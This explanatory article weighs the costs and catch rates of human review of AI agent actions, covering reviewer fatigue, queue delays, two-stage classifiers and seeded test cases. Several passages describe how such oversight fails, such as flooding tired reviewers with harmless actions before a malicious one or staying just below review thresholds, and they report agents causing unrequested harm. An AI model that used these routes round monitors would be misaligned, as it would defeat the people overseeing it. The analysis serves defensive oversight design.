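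Repeated runs don't replace new cases, however. Running 50 cases ten times gives a precise catch rate for those 50, but little more information about the next incident. The same applies to variations on one incident. If the company built its 50 most expensive cases by rewording five real failures, the range should be closer to that for five cases than for 50.

Even if the check had stopped all 50 independent cases in the top band, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. That band accounts for about $118,000 of the low tier's expected loss each month, so misses could still cost the company around $7,000 a month.

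## What review costs and how much harm it catches

In the running example, each human review costs $5 and reviewers stop 80% of harmful actions. Either number can change. Waiting times grow as the queue fills up, and reviewers who have already approved dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading closely.

### Reviewer time, delay and false blocks

The $5 could consist of $2 for two minutes of a reviewer's time, $1 for the delay to the agent's work and $2 for false blocks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured reviewer time and false blocks in the same experiment. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an AI agent's requests, half of which broke a rule the user had set. In one scenario, the user had said to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.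 Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Median time | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Expected loss at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16 seconds | 45% | 8% | $19 |
| The exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 57% | 10% | $18 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 seconds | 68% | 13% | $19 |
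| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 33 seconds | 76% | 14% | $19 |

The last column is a calculation for this example that assumes a reviewer costs $1 a minute and a false block costs $100, and leaves out delay. On those assumptions, false blocks account for at least 95% of the cost in every row. Reviewers stopped more harm when prompts gave them more information, but they also made more false blocks, so the break-even loss hardly changed. Those prompts are still much better for dangerous actions. For an action with an expected loss of $500, review with the short description saves $216 after costs, and review with the last kind of prompt saves $364.

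The volunteers saw far more malicious requests than a real reviewer would, which probably made them more suspicious, so both the catch rates and the false-block rates may be too high. The difference between the last two prompts could also be due to chance.

Delay is harder to price because it depends on how busy the reviewers are. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

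average wait = λ × E[T²]/(2(1 − ρ)).

Here λ is the number of actions arriving per minute, T is the time one review takes, E[T²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. Suppose a reviewer is busy 80% of the time and every review takes exactly two minutes. The average wait is four minutes. If 98% of reviews took one minute and 2% took 51 minutes, the average review would still take two minutes, but the average wait would be 53 minutes. A few very long reviews delay every action queued behind them, so a heavy tail in review times can also cause problems.

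Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes than those who approve actions by hand. That gives a rough idea of how much waiting for approval slows people down, although the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

Some reviews save time by catching an error before the agent builds on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when to interrupt a long task. It compares the time spent checking with the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end. The company should subtract any such saving from the cost of delay.

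### How often people approve a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human review with its auto-mode classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's usual permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

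The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have allowed only six that they refused.

The testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were more often people who clicked quickly from the start.

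In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because people can reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently. Still, the difference suggests that users read some requests carefully but seldom do so for single commands.

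Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

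This comparison is useful because it takes severity into account, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm per session.

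The experiment also has limits. The testers had no codebase to lose and may have cared less than an engineer working on a live system. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify a new default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with the results if people pay more attention to rare, important requests than to frequent, routine ones, but the study didn't test this.

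A low catch rate at approval prompts may also understate how much people catch overall. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. Other users stop reviewing altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file incidents involving agents, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the command's effect clear. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine whatever the script contains.

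### When more review protects less

If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the break-even probability, c/(rS), rises by a factor of 3.4. In the low tier, it would rise from 1 in 748 to 1 in 220. At the running example's catch rate of 80%, it is 1 in 3,520.

Reviewing the average high-tier action would remain worthwhile, because even a 5% chance of stopping a harm is worth $25 when the expected loss is $500. But at a catch rate of 17%, high-tier actions would still cause $830,000 in losses a month instead of $200,000. The low tier's share of the remaining loss would drop from 52% to 21%, so most of that loss would come from the tier that the company thought it had covered.

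Suppose the company's reviewers catch 17% of harm when they handle only the 2,000 high-tier actions, which prevents $170,000 of loss a month. The company then adds the riskiest 10,000 low-tier actions, which hold half of the low tier's expected loss, and the extra prompts lower the catch rate to 5%. The reviewers now handle six times as many actions, with a total expected loss of $1.11 million, but prevent only $55,500 of it, about a third as much as before.

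The break-even rule can include this effect. Let E be the total expected loss of the actions already under review, and d the amount by which one more review lowers the catch rate for all of them. Reviewing another action with expected loss g prevents rg but gives up dE elsewhere, so it is worthwhile only if

g > (c + dE)/r.

In the running example, E is $1 million. If every thousand extra reviews lowered the catch rate by one percentage point, dE would be $10 per review, twice the cost of the review itself. The break-even loss would rise from $6.25 to $18.75. Dividing the work among more people would reduce d, since each would see fewer prompts.

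### A simulation of tired reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* works out what such a decline does to the best threshold, using 125 coding-agent actions that its author labelled by hand. A scoring system sends actions above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every harmful action in the first C reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. A low threshold therefore reduces the catch rate by sending the reviewer too many actions, while a high one lets dangerous actions run without review. The simulation covers every threshold for three values of C.

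| Reviews before fatigue starts (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if every action goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything is worse than using the best threshold in all three cases. The best thresholds still send a high share to review because the set consists mostly of difficult cases, 83 of which count as dangerous.

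The share of dangerous actions a reviewer misses depends on the order of the queue as well as its length. Under the same formula with C at 50, a reviewer who saw the 83 dangerous actions first would miss only about 14% of them, even if all 125 were in the queue. No real score could sort the actions perfectly, but a company can put those with the highest expected loss at the start of a shift.

An attacker could exploit the same decline by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. With C at 25, a policy that reviews 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. If the policy reviews only 26%, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has sent about 100.

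The paper makes clear that the fatigue curve behind these results is an assumption. It takes the idea from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also simulates its human reviewers. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence for a decline of this size. Their catch rate fell by about 70% over 50 prompts, while the simulated rate falls by 80% over 40. But the testers started at 17% and the simulated reviewers at 100%, and two points are weak evidence of the curve's shape. The simulation is therefore a poor source for the value of d, though it does give good reason to measure it.

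### The price of a reviewer's minute

Reviewers' time is limited even if they never tire. When reviews take different amounts of time, the company should rank actions by the loss averted per minute of review and work down the list until time runs out. In a separate example that leaves out delay and false blocks, a team has 3,000 minutes a month to review three kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Actions per month | Minutes per review | Loss averted per review | Loss averted per minute |
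|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure change | 300 | 10 | $400 | $40 |
| Deletion | 1,000 | 1 | $80 | $80 |
| Payment | 1,000 | 2 | $40 | $20 |

If the team ranked actions by loss averted per review, it would spend all its time on infrastructure changes and avert $120,000. If it ranked them by loss averted per minute of review, it would review every deletion first, then 200 of the infrastructure changes, and avert $160,000.

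One more minute would go towards another infrastructure change and avert $40. That is the price of a reviewer's minute, θ, and the company should charge it to every review. If a review takes m minutes and costs k in delay and false blocks, the break-even probability becomes

(k + θm)/(rS).

When the reviewer has time to spare, θ is just the reviewer's pay. In the running example, k is $3, m is 2 and θ is $1, so the full cost is the usual $5. If θ were $40, the full cost would be $83 and the low tier's break-even probability would rise from 1 in 3,520 to 1 in 212.

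A company can also use this price to decide when to hire. Another 1,000 minutes of reviewer time would cost about $1,000 in pay and let the team review the remaining 100 infrastructure changes, averting $40,000 in harm. A threshold that a company has raised because its reviewers are busy may therefore be right for this week and still be a sign that it has too few reviewers.

Workload varies from hour to hour, so a fixed threshold leaves reviewers idle at quiet times and overwhelmed at busy ones. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media. Facebook, for example, had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Under the paper's rule, a post goes to review only if the loss that review would avoid, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. If a company set the weight so that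 each waiting action offset $10 of avoidable loss, an action with $80 of avoidable loss would join the queue only when fewer than eight similar actions were waiting. The rule adjusts to demand without a forecast, but Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

### Congestion raises the threshold

Bartolucci and Vivo let reviewers decide how long to spend on each item as well as whether to look at it. In their model, spending time u on an action lowers the chance that harm gets through from p to p × e^(−κu), where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. The reviewer minimises

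θu + pS × e^(−κu),

which is the price of the time plus the expected loss that remains. The first moment of review costs θ per unit of time and removes κpS, so it is worth starting only if

p > θ/(κS).

This is the break-even rule again, because a very short review costs θu and catches a share κu of harm.

The queue determines θ. Each extra minute of review makes every later item wait longer, and the effect grows as reviewers approach full capacity. In the paper's worked example, risky items become more common, so reviewers have more work. They are busy 62% of the time instead of 50%, the average wait more than doubles, and θ roughly triples. The threshold for review rises from an error probability of 10.6% to 32.9%. Items with a 20% chance of error, which would have been reviewed before, now go through unchecked, and items still above the threshold get less review time than before.

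So when dangerous work surges, each item gets less scrutiny, even though nobody is tired or careless. Because S is in the denominator, a company that sets a separate threshold for each kind of action can make sure it drops reviews first where the potential harm is smallest.

The figures in the example are illustrative. The model assumes one team of interchangeable reviewers, and that an error does the same harm however long the review took. If careful reviewers find the worst errors first, the errors they miss would be less harmful than the model predicts. A bigger problem is that attackers can learn where the threshold is and stay just below it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random.

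### Two-stage review

A company can save reviewer time by using a cheap check to settle the clear cases and sending only the rest to a more expensive one. If the first check costs c₁ per action, the second costs c₂, and a share q of actions reaches the second, the average cost per action is c₁ + qc₂.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting dangerous information from its models. A small classifier screens every conversation and passes about 10% to a second classifier that costs three times as much. The second stage therefore adds about 30 cents to each $1 spent on the first, so the first accounts for 77% of the total. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), the cheap stage saves money only if the share it settles is larger than the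 ratio of its cost to the second stage's. That ratio is one third here, and the first stage settles about nine-tenths of conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold loosely, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. A false alarm at that stage leads only to a second check. The researchers set the threshold for refusal so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of a large sample of ordinary conversations.

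The first check can also block the worst cases if its score has two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their first stage was a probe, a tiny classifier that uses the main model's internal activity as input and takes almost no compute to run. It allowed requests with low scores, blocked those with high scores and sent the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either stage alone, though the margins of error were wide.

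They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error rate on separate validation data, with a weight of 50 for blocking ordinary requests, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for blocking harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. The company could instead use its costs. Suppose the first check's score translates into an expected loss g, and that blocking a harmless action outright costs B. Letting the action run costs g, sending it to a person costs c + (1 − r)g, and blocking it costs about B if harm is unlikely. A person should therefore see the action when g is between

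c/r and (B − c)/(1 − r).

The table uses a review cost of $5 and a B of $500. B is higher than the earlier $100 because no reviewer is there to correct the mistake.

| Human catch rate | Let the action run below | Block it outright above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6.25 | $2,475 |
| 17% | $29 | $596 |
| 5% | $100 | $521 |

As reviewers catch less harm, the range of actions worth sending to them narrows. The lower risk limit rises, as it does in any congested queue, but the upper limit also falls, so the company should block more of its most dangerous actions without review.

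The company should set the two thresholds together. For a three-stage system that sorts documents, *CascadeFilter* (2026) searches for the cheapest pair of thresholds that reaches a target accuracy. The first threshold determines how many documents need the second stage, and both determine how many need the third, which is the most expensive. Changing one threshold alone can therefore move costs to a later stage instead of reducing them.

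A second check also adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. When the second stage sees only what the first has flagged, and their errors are independent, their catch rates multiply and so do their false-block rates. Together they block fewer harmless actions than the first stage alone, but they also miss more harmful ones. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that the reduction in false blocks disappears if the second stage repeats the first one's errors, which is a risk when both use similar models. It recommends a second stage that relies on a different developer's model, different evidence or fixed rules.

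In Anthropic's experiment, if people answering ordinary prompts had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught six of its 116 misses and raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. If people had instead had the final say over what the classifier blocked, they would have approved 800 of those 937 commands, and the overall catch rate would have dropped to 13%. A warning that the classifier had flagged the command would presumably have made them more careful. Still, a company that lets users override a block should make the override prompt look very different from a routine one.

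### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

Reviewers can't be relied on to report their own lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed and observed 12 people, who could describe times when they had checked an AI agent's work less carefully but often hadn't noticed it happening. Records are often missing too. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions.

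A better method is to plant known harmful requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewers stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, guidance for the Australian government. They also recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how quickly reviewers decide. When the workload exceeds the limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

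In the running example, 20 seeded cases a month would cost about $40 in reviewer time. After a year, the company would have 240 results, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. Detecting fatigue takes more cases. To have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the company would need about 100 seeded cases early in reviewers' sessions and 100 late. It should choose the positions at random, so that fast and slow reviewers both see early and late cases.

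The seeded cases have to be safe to approve, as in Anthropic's study, and hard to distinguish from real requests. They should represent both large and small harms. The company also needs to include harmless requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

Seeding can change the catch rate it is used to measure. The high tier has about 20 harmful actions among 2,000, so adding 20 more roughly doubles how often reviewers see one. That may keep reviewers more alert and raise the catch rate, which would then fall again if the company stopped seeding.

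Reid and colleagues also suggest giving past cases to reviewers who have plenty of time, then comparing the share of harmful actions they catch with the share reviewers catch under a normal workload. If the unhurried reviewers catch 90% and the busy ones catch 20%, the company needs fewer prompts or more reviewers. If both groups catch 20%, extra time won't help, and the company should change what the prompt shows or take the decision away from the reviewer.
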